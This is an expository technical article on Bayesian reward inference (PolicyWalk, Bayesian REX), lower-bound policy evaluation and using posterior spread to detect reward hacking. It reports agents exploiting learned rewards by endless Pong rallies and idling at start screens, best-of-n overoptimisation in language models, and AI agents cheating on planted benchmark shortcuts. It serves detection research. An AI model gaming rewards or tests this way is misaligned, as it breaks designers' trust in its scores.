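# Using uncertainty about inferred rewards to rank policies and detect reward hacking

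## Inferred rewards and why one best guess can be exploited

In reinforcement learning, a *reward function* assigns a number to each situation a program gets into, and training searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. For many tasks, nobody knows how to write this function down. People can recognise considerate driving or a helpful answer, but they struggle to define either. Researchers therefore infer the reward function from examples, such as recordings of people doing the task or judgements about which of two recordings is better.

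Many reward functions usually fit the examples about equally well, and a program trained on just one of them can score highly for behaviour nobody wanted. One remedy is to keep all the plausible reward functions, score the trained program under each, and be suspicious when the average is high but some of the scores are very low.

### States, policies and returns

The best-known tests of this idea use old Atari video games. In Pong, for instance, two players bat a ball back and forth, and a player wins a point when the opponent misses. The *state* is the situation at one moment, here the positions and speeds of the ball and the bats. A *policy* is a rule that says how an agent acts in each state. One recorded run of a policy is a *rollout*, or trajectory, and the total reward a rollout collects is its *return*. The return of a policy is the average over its rollouts. (Theoretical papers often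 shrink later rewards, multiplying a reward t steps away by γ^t for some γ below 1, so that endless runs still have a finite return.)

A *demonstration* is a recording of a person or another program performing the task. A *learned reward* is a reward function that a program has estimated from demonstrations or preferences, rather than one a programmer wrote.

Atari games suit this research because they come with a score. Researchers can hide the score from the agent, infer a reward from recordings, train the agent on that reward, and then use the score to measure how good its behaviour was. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, blacked out the score on the screen so that the learned reward could not depend on it.

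### Many reward functions, one behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from behaviour and looks for the reward function that the behaviour maximises. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) named the central difficulty "degeneracy", meaning that a large set of reward functions makes the observed policy optimal. A trivial example is a reward of zero everywhere, under which every policy is optimal, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out.

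The same behavior can have several plausible explanations. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) describes a problem with four states in which an expert keeps returning to state 1, and from there lands in state 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The recordings fit three explanations: the expert could value state 1 itself, or the reward could be in state 2 or in state 3, with state 1 only a way to get there.

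More recordings of the same kind do not help much, because several reward functions typically remain consistent with the data even when the data are infinite (*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). More varied recordings help more. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) proves that, in problems with a bonus for keeping actions random, demonstrations in sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount factors, determine the reward function up to a constant. A handful of recordings of one game does not meet either condition.

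### Reward hacking

The ambiguity matters because training pushes the agent towards whatever behaviour the learned reward scores highest, including in situations that no recording covers, whereas it would matter little if the agent only copied the demonstrator.

In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents on rewards fitted to comparisons between clips a second or two long. In one variant, they gathered all the comparisons at the start of training. The Pong agent then sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to win any, and played extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence. It was maximising a learned reward that captured only part of the game.

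This is *reward hacking*: scoring highly under the learned reward without doing what the designers wanted the reward to capture. A policy that does this is an *exploit policy*. One natural example is a policy that keeps the agent alive without playing the game. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) observe in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* that if a learned reward gives a little credit at every time step, long runs that do the wrong thing may look good. For example, a reward of 0.01 per step adds up to 1,000 over 100,000 idle steps. An agent that plays properly and finishes in 3,000 steps would need to average a third of a point per step to match that.

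Ibarz and colleagues deliberately produced this effect by freezing reward models from successful runs and training new agents on them from scratch. In three games (Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye), the agents found loopholes that raised the predicted reward while the true game score collapsed. When annotators instead kept labelling new behaviour during training, the hacking did not persist, because they could mark down a loophole soon after the agent began to use it. Anyone who has to judge a finished policy from a fixed set of recordings faces the same limitation as the frozen models, because they cannot add labels for new behaviour.

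Agents exploit hand-written tests in a similar way. *BAITBENCH* (2026) plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, and all seven AI agents cheated, at rates from 20.8% to 76.1%. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) reports that violation rates generally rose across model releases, though the figures also depend on how many loopholes the tasks offered.

### A probability for every candidate

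Ramachandran and Amir's response to degeneracy was to stop choosing. They gave each candidate reward function R a probability in the light of the demonstrations D, using Bayes' rule:

P(R | D) = P(D | R) × P(R) / P(D)

P(R) is the *prior*, the probability of R before seeing the demonstrations. It can be flat, or it can favour reward functions that are near zero in most states. P(D | R) is the *likelihood*, the probability that a demonstrator who cared about R would have produced the demonstrations. P(D) is the same for every candidate and only makes the probabilities add up to one. The result, P(R | D), is the *posterior over rewards*.

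The likelihood needs a model of the demonstrator. Ramachandran and Amir assumed somebody who tries to maximise reward and mostly succeeds:

P(action a in state s | R) = exp(β Q\*(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q\*(s, b))

Here Q\*(s, a) is the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally under R from then on, and the sum runs over all available actions b. The number β sets how reliably the demonstrator is assumed to choose better actions. At β = 0 every action is equally probable, so the recordings carry no information about R. At β = 2, if two actions have Q\* values that differ by 1, the demonstrator picks the better one about 88% of the time, and larger values of β make mistakes rarer.

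In an example with invented numbers, there are only two candidate reward functions for Pong. The first gives +1 for each point won and −1 for each point lost, while the second gives only the −1. The demonstrators played cautiously, so their recordings have probability 0.08 under the first candidate and 0.10 under the second. With equal priors, the posterior probabilities are about 44% for the first and 56% for the second. A *MAP policy* (for maximum a posteriori) is trained on only the most probable reward function, which here gives it nothing for winning points. It can earn the maximum reward of 0 by rallying endlessly. Under the first candidate, the rally also earns 0, but a 21–0 win earns 21. The full posterior retains the 44% probability that endless rallying earns far less than winning would, but the MAP policy's training ignores it.

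The posterior in these problems typically has several peaks, so Ramachandran and Amir judged the mean reward function more representative than the highest peak. They also proved that the optimal policy for the mean reward function has the smallest expected loss over the posterior, which is a good reason to train on the mean. But that policy can still have an excellent average and a disastrous result under one candidate reward function in twenty. Detecting this requires evaluating the policy on individual samples from the posterior.

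Sampling took the most computation. The posterior has no convenient formula, so Ramachandran and Amir used Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk that visits reward functions in proportion to their probability. Each step of their algorithm, PolicyWalk, proposes a small change to the current reward function, computes how probable the demonstrations are under the new one, and accepts or rejects the change accordingly. This likelihood depends on Q\*, the action values under optimal behavior for the proposed reward function, so the algorithm has to solve the control problem for each candidate it evaluates.

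In a small problem, a slight change to the reward function usually leaves the best policy the same or nearly the same, so a few corrections to the old solution are enough. Ramachandran and Amir ran their method on random problems with 10 to 1,000 states. Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024) note in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the original method may still need to solve the planning problem thousands of times. In an Atari game, each solution is a full training run. Brown, Coleman and colleagues estimate that one sample takes more than ten hours on a graphics processor, so a chain of 100,000 samples would take over a century.

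Later methods avoid the inner loop. Bajgar and colleagues sample Q-values and compute the matching rewards, which takes less computation than going from rewards to Q-values. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces the sampling with a fitted approximation. Bayesian REX, the 2020 method of Brown, Coleman and colleagues, changes the likelihood so that it needs only ranked demonstrations.

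### Guaranteeing a return nobody can observe

With a posterior in hand one can ask how good a particular policy is likely to be. Brown, Coleman and colleagues state the problem, *high-confidence policy evaluation*, as follows. Given a policy π, demonstrations D and a small number δ, find a lower bound L(π, D) such that

Pr( return of π under R\* ≥ L(π, D) ) ≥ 1 − δ

where R\* is the demonstrator's true reward function. With δ = 0.05, the true return should be at least L with 95% probability.

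In the standard reinforcement learning version of this problem, the data include samples of the true reward, and the policy that generated them is usually known. Brown and Niekum (2019) stress in *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* that learning from demonstrations provides neither reward samples nor a known policy. Because R\* never appears in the data, the posterior must be used in its place, so the bound is only as trustworthy as the prior and the demonstrator model.

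Brown and Niekum also gave the first practical answer, in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), which later papers cite by its 2018 publication date. They put an upper bound on a slightly different quantity, the *policy loss*, which is the return of the best possible policy under R\* minus the return of the policy under test. They assumed the reward was a weighted sum of known features of the state and required the absolute values of the weights to sum to 1. Otherwise, multiplying every weight by ten would multiply the loss by ten without changing anyone's behaviour.

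The procedure draws reward functions from the posterior, computes the policy's loss under each, sorts the losses and reads off a high percentile, such as the 95th. A finite sample only estimates that percentile, so Brown and Niekum moved a little further up the list for safety. With 1,000 samples they would take the 961st smallest loss where the plain estimate is the 950th. (The correction treats the samples as independent, which neighbouring steps of a random walk are not.)

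The test used 200 random worlds of 9 by 9 squares, with policies from an existing learning algorithm. The bound at the 95th percentile was above the true loss in 98% of cases. It was also far tighter than the theoretical guarantee available at the time, which needed 23,146 demonstrations to reach the value the method gave after one.

An experiment in a driving simulator tested more directly which policy to trust. The method had to rank three policies using a single 100-step demonstration of collision-free driving. Brown and Niekum compared it with a cruder bound based on how often each feature occurs under the policy and in the demonstration, with the worst possible weights on those features.

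| Driving policy | Collisions | Loss bound from posterior samples | Worst-case loss bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids cars, prefers the right lane | 0 | 0.85 | 5.51 |
| Stays on the road, ignores cars | 13.65 | 1.09 | 1.93 |
| Stays on the road, tries to hit cars | 42.75 | 2.44 | 4.11 |

The posterior samples ranked the policies correctly, but the worst-case bound ranked the safe driver last. This happened because the safe driver kept to one lane while the demonstrator wandered between lanes, and collisions were too rare to outweigh that difference.

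The method's bounds became unreliable when confidence in the demonstrator was set too high. With a demonstrator who acted at random a fifth of the time, confidence values above 1 and up to 10 gave accurate bounds. At 50, the sampler treated the demonstrator's mistakes as deliberate choices, and the bound often fell below the true loss. The procedure doesn't provide a way to find the right value, and Brown and Niekum left the tuning to future work. As in the original Bayesian approach, every sample required solving the control problem, which limited the method to small tasks.

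### Reward models and best-of-n

The same difficulties arise with language models. Here the policy is the language model, which maps a prompt to a response. A *reward model* gives each response a numerical score for its quality, given the prompt. Developers commonly train the reward model to predict which of two responses people prefer, as Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*.

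The simplest way to use a reward model is *best-of-n* selection, in which a language model writes n responses to a prompt and the one the reward model scores highest becomes the answer. This selection can produce reward hacking even without further training. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) used a learned reward model to select among a small language model's answers to school mathematics problems. Accuracy peaked at 79.3% but dropped to 71.5% by n = 512. On harder reasoning tasks outside mathematics, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

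When n is large, the highest scores matter most. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where*, calculate that at n = 64 about half of all selected responses come from the top 1% of scores, so a reward model can be accurate on average and still fail among the responses that get selected. It is less clear how often this happens. In public collections of responses covering several subjects, they found that such failures were rare and all occurred in code generation. However, those collections held only 32 responses per prompt, so they cannot show a decline that begins at larger n.

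## Sampling reward functions from ranked demonstrations

The older Bayesian method has to solve the task again for every candidate reward function. Bayesian Reward Extrapolation, or Bayesian REX, avoids this by instead using a person's judgments of which of two recordings is better. A candidate reward function is probable to the extent that it gives the better recording the higher return. Calculating a return only requires adding up the rewards in an existing recording, with no planning or access to the game.

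Brown and colleagues started from an earlier method, Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation (T-REX), which fits a neural network to such labels but produces only one reward function. Bayesian REX uses the same labels but samples many reward functions that agree with them.

### A likelihood built from comparisons

The input is a set of demonstrations τ_1, …, τ_m and a list of pairs (i, j), where demonstration j is ranked above demonstration i. The list need not cover every pair. The rankings can come from a person, from the order in which a learner produced the demonstrations as it improved, or from adding more and more random actions to a policy and assuming that it performs worse as a result.

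Let R(τ) be the return of a recording τ under a candidate reward function R. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons, turns two returns into a probability:

P(j is labelled better than i | R) = exp(β R(τ_j)) / (exp(β R(τ_i)) + exp(β R(τ_j)))

The probability depends only on the difference between the returns. With β = 1, it is 50% when two recordings have equal returns, 73% when the difference is 1, and 95% when the difference is 3. Here β represents confidence in the labels rather than in the demonstrator's skill. The likelihood of the whole list is the product of these probabilities over all pairs.

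The demonstrator therefore doesn't have to play well. Bad play still shows what to avoid if it is labelled correctly, and the inferred reward can favour better play than any in the recordings. In the shooting game Beam Rider, the best demonstration scored 1,332 points, and a policy trained on the mean of the sampled reward functions averaged about 5,500.

### Rewards as weighted sums of features

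An Atari state is an image, so the reward function has to be a neural network or something equally flexible. If every proposal changed the whole network, each one would require passing all the frames of all the recordings through it again. Brown and colleagues instead train the network once and freeze everything except its last layer. The frozen part converts a state s into 64 numbers, the features φ(s), and the reward is a weighted sum of them:

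R(s) = w · φ(s) = w_1 φ_1(s) + … + w_64 φ_64(s)

A candidate reward function is now just a list of 64 weights, w. The return of a recording becomes

R(τ) = Σ_s w · φ(s) = w · Σ_s φ(s) = w · Φ_τ

where Φ_τ is the sum of the features over all states in the recording. Since Φ_τ does not depend on w, the program calculates it once per recording and stores it. With 12 recordings and 64 features, computing all the returns for a new proposal takes 768 multiplications. Without the stored sums, and with recordings of 1,000 frames, it would take 12,000 passes through the network.

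For m recordings of T frames, k features, N proposals and a network that needs C operations per frame, the total work falls from order mTNC to order mTC + mkN, because the network runs only at the start instead of for every proposal.

On an ordinary laptop, without its graphics processor, Brown and colleagues drew 100,000 samples in about five minutes, or 3 milliseconds each. The older method's ten hours or more for a single sample is at least 12 million times as long. (The five minutes leave out training the features, which used a graphics processor.)

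### The sampling loop

Brown and colleagues fix the length of w at 1, so that the squares of the 64 weights sum to 1 and returns under different samples are comparable. The sampler, again a random walk, then runs as follows:

1. Start from a random w of length 1 and calculate its likelihood times its prior probability.
2. Propose a new w by adding a normally distributed random number with standard deviation σ to each weight, then dividing by the length of the result to bring it back to 1.
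3. Calculate the likelihood times the prior for the proposal, and divide it by the value for the current w.
4. Draw a random number between 0 and 1. If it is smaller than this ratio, move to the proposal. If not, stay and record the current w again.
5. Return to step 2.

The walk always moves to a proposal that is more probable than the current reward function, and it moves with probability 1/2 to one that is half as probable. These rules use only the ratio of the two probabilities, so the term P(D) in Bayes' rule, which is hard to calculate, cancels out.

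| Setting in the Atari experiments | Value |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 12 |
| Labelled pairs | 66 |
| Features | 64 |
| Confidence in the labels, β | 1 |
| Length of w | 1 |
| Proposal size, σ | 0.005 (0.05 in Seaquest) |
| Steps | 200,000 |
| Discarded at the start (burn-in) | 5,000 |
| Kept afterwards | every 20th, about 9,750 in all |

The early steps go because they depend on the random starting point, and the thinning reduces the similarity between neighbouring samples.

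The demonstrations came from a reinforcement learning agent at successive stages of training on the true game score. Brown and colleagues also used the true score to rank the recordings, though they masked the score and the number of lives in the images. The labels therefore contained no mistakes, whereas human judges can be expected to make some.

### Training the features

The network that produces the features learns from the same 12 recordings. It takes four consecutive greyscale frames, so that motion is visible, and compresses them to 64 numbers.

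The simplest approach would be to train it on the ranking alone. Brown and Niekum did this in their 2019 workshop version of the method, with 65 features. In some games the resulting posterior was less useful for ranking policies, and they suspected that the features had overfitted to the few rankings available. The 2020 version keeps the ranking task and adds four tasks that need no labels:

- **Inverse dynamics:** predict which action the agent took between two successive states. Features that follow the agent's own movement are enough for this.
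- **Forward dynamics:** predict the features of the next state from the current features and the action, five times in a row. This requires information about short-term changes in the game.
- **Temporal distance:** estimate how many time steps separate two states from the same recording, which favours features that track long-term progress.
- **Autoencoding:** reconstruct the original frames from the features, which discourages the network from discarding any part of the picture.

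For most games, training used 60,000 pairs of clips, each clip 50 to 100 time steps long, with one from a better recording than the other. For the racing game Enduro, Brown and colleagues used pairs of nearly complete recordings with some frames skipped, because earlier work had found that this gave better results. Every task except the autoencoder used a single layer to make its prediction from the features, which encourages the network to store information in a form that a weighted sum can use.

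Plots of the features suggest that some of them track the score. In Enduro, certain features rise when the agent overtakes a car and others fall when a car overtakes the agent. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to destroy bricks, a broken brick often produces a small spike. But many of the Breakout features also drift steadily as the game goes on, so a weighted sum of the features can reward the passage of time as easily as it can reward broken bricks.

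Brown and colleagues tested the pre-training by leaving parts of it out. For each set of features they trained one policy on the mean reward function and one on the most probable, and measured true game scores over 30 rollouts. The table gives both scores, lower first. (The paper's ablation and its main results attach the labels "mean" and "MAP" to opposite policies. The separate evaluations of the Enduro and Seaquest policies agree with the main results, so the labels in the ablation are probably the wrong ones.)

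| Game | Ranking task only | Four label-free tasks only | All five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 3,817 / 4,276 | 144 / 180 | 5,505 / 5,870 |
| Breakout | 390 / 410 | 360 / 367 | 391 / 393 |
| Enduro | 473 / 479 | 0 / 0 | 135 / 488 |
| Seaquest | 671 / 675 | 674 / 683 | 606 / 735 |
| Space Invaders | 1,396 / 1,482 | 391 / 396 | 961 / 1,119 |

The ranking task is clearly necessary, since without it the policies did badly in Beam Rider, Enduro and Space Invaders. The case for the label-free tasks is much weaker. Brown and colleagues report that the full combination beats the ranking task alone in three of the five games. That is true when comparing the better of the two policies in each table cell, but averaged over both policies, the combination is ahead only in Beam Rider. The ablation measures how well a newly trained policy plays, not whether the extra tasks improve the lower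 bounds, which was the reason to worry about overfitting.

The sampler keeps the 64 features frozen. The posterior therefore captures uncertainty about their weights but not about the features themselves, even though the network learned them from 12 recordings and the same ranking that the likelihood uses.

### The prior on the worst demonstration

The 2019 version used a flat prior. In the 2020 version, Brown and colleagues added a restriction because rewards learned by neural networks need strong regularisation (limits on which functions are allowed) before reinforcement learning works well on them. The formula they print is

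log P(w) = 0 if exp(β w · Φ_1) < 0, and −∞ otherwise

where Φ_1 is the feature sum of the lowest-ranked demonstration. This cannot be right, because an exponential is never negative, so the formula would give every w a probability of zero. The same formula appears in Brown's dissertation (Brown (2020), in *Safe and Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). The surrounding text makes the intention clear: the prior should exclude any w that gives the worst demonstration a negative return. The condition should therefore be w · Φ_1 ≥ 0.

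Brown and colleagues add that this prior merely shifts the range of the returns. Their reason is that the ranking likelihood stays the same under affine transformations of the reward, meaning multiplication by a number and addition of a constant. Multiplication does change the likelihood, in the same way as a change in β, but the fixed length of w rules it out here. The constant is a bigger problem. Adding the same amount to every *return* would indeed cancel out in the comparisons, but a reward function pays per frame. A constant c per frame adds c × T to the return of a recording with T frames, so the difference between two recordings changes by

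c × (T_j − T_i)

and this is zero only if they are equally long. For example, take a constant of 0.01 and recordings of 1,000 and 1,500 frames. The longer one gains 5 on the shorter one, which multiplies the odds in its favour by e^5, or about 148.

Recordings in these games are unlikely to be equally long. Brown and colleagues also saved agents at four stages of training to use as test policies. These agents' runs averaged from 1,373 to 2,965 frames in Beam Rider and from 203 to 1,021 in Breakout, and the better agents lasted longer. When better recordings are longer, the labels favour reward functions that give positive reward for every frame. The prior also favours these functions, because it removes candidates that penalise time so heavily that the worst player's total reward is negative. Comparing the 2019 and 2020 versions' results can't show how much the prior matters, since the features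 and weight scaling also changed.

Brown describes a related method that trains agents on rewards learned from automatically ranked Atari recordings. The learned reward often gave a small positive amount for staying alive, and some agents sat at the start screen to collect it. He dealt with this by adding four recordings of an agent doing nothing for 500 steps and ranking them last.

### Sixty-six comparisons from one ranking

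Twelve recordings form 12 × 11 / 2 = 66 pairs, and the likelihood multiplies 66 probabilities as if each label were a separate piece of evidence. But the labels all come from one ranking, and the 11 comparisons between neighbours in it imply the other 55. For example, if recording 3 is better than recording 2, and recording 2 is better than recording 1, then recording 3 is better than recording 1, so a label for that pair adds nothing new.

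Each labelled pair requires w · (Φ_j − Φ_i) > 0, which restricts the weights to one side of a plane through the origin. Brown's dissertation proves, under simplifying assumptions, that each new random constraint of this kind halves the set of wrong reward functions that remain, so seven would remove about 99% of them. But the 55 implied comparisons exclude no reward functions beyond those the other 11 already exclude.

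The Bradley-Terry likelihood, however, treats the implied comparisons as additional evidence. If a reward function gives all 12 recordings the same return, each of the 66 comparisons has probability one half, so the likelihood is 2^−66, or about 1 in 7 × 10^19. But a random guess at the order would be right with probability 1/12!, or about 1 in 479 million. The ranking therefore provides about 29 bits of evidence against this reward function relative to one that fits the order perfectly, while the likelihood counts it as 66 bits.

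The posterior is therefore too narrow wherever the ranking constrains the weights. For policies that resemble the demonstrations, the 5% lower bound is then too close to the mean, which makes these policies look safer than they should.

The ranking leaves w unconstrained in most directions. The likelihood depends on w only through the differences between 12 feature sums, and these differences span at most 11 dimensions. Since w has 64 dimensions, the likelihood doesn't change along at least 53 independent directions. The prior restricts at most one more direction. A policy whose feature sums differ from those of the demonstrations along these unconstrained directions will have widely varying returns across the samples, whether it plays well or badly.

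### When to use ranked demonstrations

Brown and colleagues compared Bayesian REX with the older method on tasks small enough for both. They generated 100 random 6-by-6 grid worlds, with four known features and a hidden reward function, and trained a policy on the mean of each method's samples. The table shows the average policy loss.

| Method and data | 2 demonstrations | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
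| Older method, random play without labels | 3.512 | 3.319 | 2.791 | 3.078 | 3.158 |
| Bayesian REX, random play with ranking | 1.796 | 0.393 | 0.026 | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| Older method, optimal play | 0.045 | 0.034 | 0.018 | 0.009 | 0.006 |
| Bayesian REX, optimal play | 0.051 | 0.045 | 0.040 | 0.034 | 0.034 |

The older method hardly improved with more data from random play. With β set to 50, it again treated mistakes as deliberate choices. Brown and colleagues also tried a variant of the older method that accepts labels for good and bad demonstrations. With 20 demonstrations, the variant's loss was still above 0.8, compared with 0.006 for Bayesian REX.

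The older method did better on optimal demonstrations, because each optimal action is also evidence against every other action the demonstrator could have taken. Bayesian REX needs worse behavior to compare with the demonstrations, so Brown and colleagues generated random rollouts and labelled them as inferior. These labels separate good play from random play but don't distinguish degrees of good play, and the loss stopped falling at 0.034.

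The older method is therefore preferable when there are a few nearly optimal demonstrations and a computer can solve the task quickly. Bayesian REX is better when the demonstrations are mixed or poor but someone can rank them. In a game such as Breakout, only Bayesian REX is feasible.

The tiny losses in the table are weak evidence of how precisely the method can infer a reward function in Atari. Thirty ranked demonstrations give 435 pairs to determine four weights on features that the researchers supplied. The Atari experiments had only 66 pairs to determine 64 weights, and the network had to learn the features.

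### Assumptions behind the samples

Brown and colleagues state that the safety of their bounds depends on the assumptions of good feature pre-training, accurate preferences and rapid mixing. In the Atari experiments, they ranked demonstrations by the true score, so the preferences were accurate. Mixing is rapid when the random walk covers the posterior quickly. If mixing is slow, even thousands of samples may come from only a small region of the posterior.

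The evidence on mixing comes from the 2019 version, in which Brown and Niekum plotted three of the 65 weights for Breakout over 100,000 steps and judged that they mixed rapidly. In that version the absolute values of the weights summed to 1, so they averaged about 0.015, and a typical change of 0.005 was a third of that. In the 2020 version the squares of the weights sum to 1, so a typical weight is about 0.1 and the same change is a twentieth of it.

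A rough calculation suggests that the walk mixes slowly. In directions that the ranking does not constrain, two weight vectors 20 steps apart would have a correlation of about 0.98 even if the sampler accepted every proposal. The 9,750 kept samples would give about as much information on a policy's mean return as 80 independent ones. On average, only four of 80 draws fall in the lowest 5%, so the lower bound for an unfamiliar policy could change noticeably from one run to the next. The Seaquest walk, whose proposals are ten times larger, would mix up to a hundred times faster. One can check how much the lower bounds vary by repeating the walk from several random starting points, since 200,000 steps take about ten minutes.

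## Turning the samples into a ranking and a warning

The sampler produces a long list of weight vectors, each defining a reward function that fits the ranked demonstrations reasonably well. To judge a policy, we calculate its return under every one of these reward functions. The average return estimates how good the policy is. The lowest returns show how bad it could plausibly be, given the demonstrations.

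### Scoring a policy

Brown and colleagues score a policy in six steps:

1. Run the policy 100 times.
2. Pass every frame through the frozen network and add up the 64 features over each rollout.
3. Average these sums over the 100 rollouts. The result is the policy's *feature counts*, Φ_π.
4. Put the sampled weight vectors in a matrix W, one per row, and multiply W by Φ_π. This gives one return for each sampled reward function.
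5. Average the returns to get the mean.
6. Sort the returns and read off the value 5% of the way up from the bottom. This is the *5% lower bound*. With 9,750 samples, it is about the 488th smallest return.

Playing the game takes nearly all the time, and it happens only once per policy. Step 4 needs 9,750 × 64 = 624,000 multiplications, which is trivial for a laptop.

Since step 3 averages over rollouts first, the lower bound reflects uncertainty about the reward but not luck within the game. A policy that collects 200 in half its rollouts and nothing in the rest gets the same scores as one that always collects 100.

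### The average of the worst cases

The 5% lower bound ignores how bad the returns below it are. Suppose that two policies have the same bound of 10, based on 1,000 samples. For one policy, the 50 lowest returns average 8, while for the other they average −400. The bound can't distinguish these policies, but the average of the lowest 5% can. This average is the *conditional value at risk*, or CVaR. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, define it for any list of sampled returns X as

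CVaR = max over σ of [ σ − (1/δ) × average of max(0, σ − X) ]

with δ = 0.05 here. The maximum occurs when σ is the 5% lower bound, and the formula then subtracts the average shortfall below that bound. CVaR is never above the lower bound. (They also prefer it for training, because finding the policy with the best lower bound is computationally intractable.)

The two measures differ most when a small share of the samples gives a policy a terrible return. If only 3% of the sampled reward functions penalise an exploit heavily, the 5% lower bound may not reflect this at all, while CVaR falls sharply. If the returns follow a normal distribution, CVaR adds little because it equals the mean minus 2.06 standard deviations, which is the same as a 2% lower bound.

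### The warning rule

The scores give two rankings, one by mean and one by lower bound. A policy may be hacking the reward if its mean is high but its lower bound is below those of ordinary policies. Ordinary policies are those that play much like the demonstrations, or that somebody has already checked, such as the four saved agents in the Atari experiments.

Brown and colleagues don't say how high the mean must be or how far the bound must fall. A universal threshold would make little sense, since the returns have no natural unit. In the 2019 version, Brown and Niekum note that the scale of the true reward is unknown, so the scores are most useful for comparing policies. Fixing the length of the weight vector makes returns comparable within one set of samples, but retraining the features can change them all.

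In Bayesian REX, the prior is meant to keep the worst demonstration's return at or above zero, so any sample that gives a policy a negative return places it below that demonstration. If the policy's 5% lower bound is negative, it falls below the worst demonstration in at least 5% of the samples.

### What makes the spread large

Let w̄ be the average of the sampled weight vectors. Under one sample w, the policy's return differs from its mean by

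(w − w̄) · Φ_π = Σ_i (w_i − w̄_i) Φ_i

Squaring this sum produces a term for every pair of features. Averaging over the samples turns each term into Φ_i C_ij Φ_j, where C_ij is the covariance of weights i and j, that is, the average of (w_i − w̄_i)(w_j − w̄_j). The mean and the *posterior spread*, measured as a standard deviation, are therefore

mean = w̄ · Φ_π

spread = √(Φ_πᵀ C Φ_π)

A feature adds a lot to the spread when its weight is uncertain and the policy produces a lot of it. The spread also depends on the covariances between weights. If two features always rise together in the demonstrations, the ranking can determine the sum of their weights but not how much belongs to each. A policy that raises both equally then has a small spread, because errors in the two weights cancel, while a policy that raises only one of them has a large spread.

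If a policy behaves the same way throughout and its average features per frame are f, then its feature counts after T frames are T × f. Every sampled return is therefore proportional to T, and so are the mean, the spread and the lower bound. Playing for twice as long doubles all three but doesn't change the sign of the bound, which is negative when more than 5% of the samples give the behaviour a negative average reward per frame.

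If the returns are roughly normally distributed, then

5% lower bound ≈ mean − 1.645 × spread

and the bound is negative exactly when the mean divided by the spread is below 1.645. The same ratio appears in work on language models. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) considers a normal posterior over the last-layer weights of a reward model. It calculates the probability that a response that seems better than the average of its group is really worse, or the reverse. This probability depends only on the estimated difference divided by its spread, and is 5% when the ratio is 1.645.

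### A worked example

For example, an invented shooting game has three features: ordinary hits, idle time steps, and hits on a new kind of target that the demonstrators never reached. Their weights are independent and normally distributed, and for simplicity the length of the weight vector is not fixed.

| Feature | Mean weight | Spread of the weight |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hit | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Idle step | 0.1 | 0.2 |
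| New kind of hit | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The small positive weight on idling could arise because better players survived longer in the demonstrations. If the weights are independent, the spread of a policy's return is the square root of the sum of (count × spread of the weight)². An ordinary policy with 20 hits and 10 idle steps has a mean return of 20 × 1.0 + 10 × 0.1 = 21, a spread of √(4² + 2²) ≈ 4.5, and a lower bound of 21 − 1.645 × 4.5 ≈ 13.6.

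| Policy | Feature counts | Mean | Spread | Mean / spread | 5% lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | (20, 10, 0) | 21.0 | 4.5 | 4.7 | 13.6 |
| Idler | (0, 1000, 0) | 100.0 | 200.0 | 0.5 | −229.0 |
| Good but unfamiliar | (60, 5, 40) | 80.5 | 41.8 | 1.9 | 11.8 |
| Idler, if the spread of the idle weight is 0.04 | (0, 1000, 0) | 100.0 | 40.0 | 2.5 | 34.2 |

The idler has the highest mean and by far the lowest bound, so the rule flags it. Idling is slightly good in some samples and slightly bad in others, and this difference adds up over a thousand idle steps.

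The unfamiliar policy makes three times as many ordinary hits as the ordinary policy and also hits the new target 40 times. Nearly all of its spread comes from the new target, whose value the demonstrations could not show. The unfamiliar policy's bound is slightly below the ordinary policy's, so it triggers a *false alarm*.

The last row shows a *missed exploit*. The idler's behaviour and mean are unchanged, but the sampled rewards for idling are now clustered much more tightly around 0.1 per step. The idler's lower bound rises to 34.2, while the ordinary policy's is about 14.4 with the new spread. The lower bound only reveals an exploit if the samples give it different values, so an exploit looks safe when all the samples contain the same error.

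In that case, longer idling makes the exploit look even better. Each idle step adds 0.1 − 1.645 × 0.04 ≈ 0.034 to the bound, so the idling policy overtakes the ordinary policy after about 420 steps. With the original spread of 0.2, each idle step instead lowers the bound by 0.229.

Scoring only the first part of each rollout, with the same number of frames for every policy, prevents length from dominating the comparison. Brown and colleagues do this in some of their tests. However, it changes what the comparison measures, because a policy gets no credit for playing well for longer.

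### Choosing what to compare with

The false alarm depends on which ordinary policy is used for comparison. A weaker one, with 10 hits and 10 idle steps, has a mean of 11 and a bound of about 6.3. Next to it, the unfamiliar policy looks fine on both mean and bound. The idler fails against either ordinary policy. A flag is therefore stronger evidence of reward hacking when the flagged policy's bound is far below those of all the ordinary policies than when it is just below the best of them.

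Comparing two separate lower bounds also discards information, because the low returns of the two policies may come from different reward functions. Brown, Niekum and Petrik describe an alternative that subtracts the return of a baseline, such as the demonstrator, under each sampled reward function:

w · (Φ_π − Φ_baseline)

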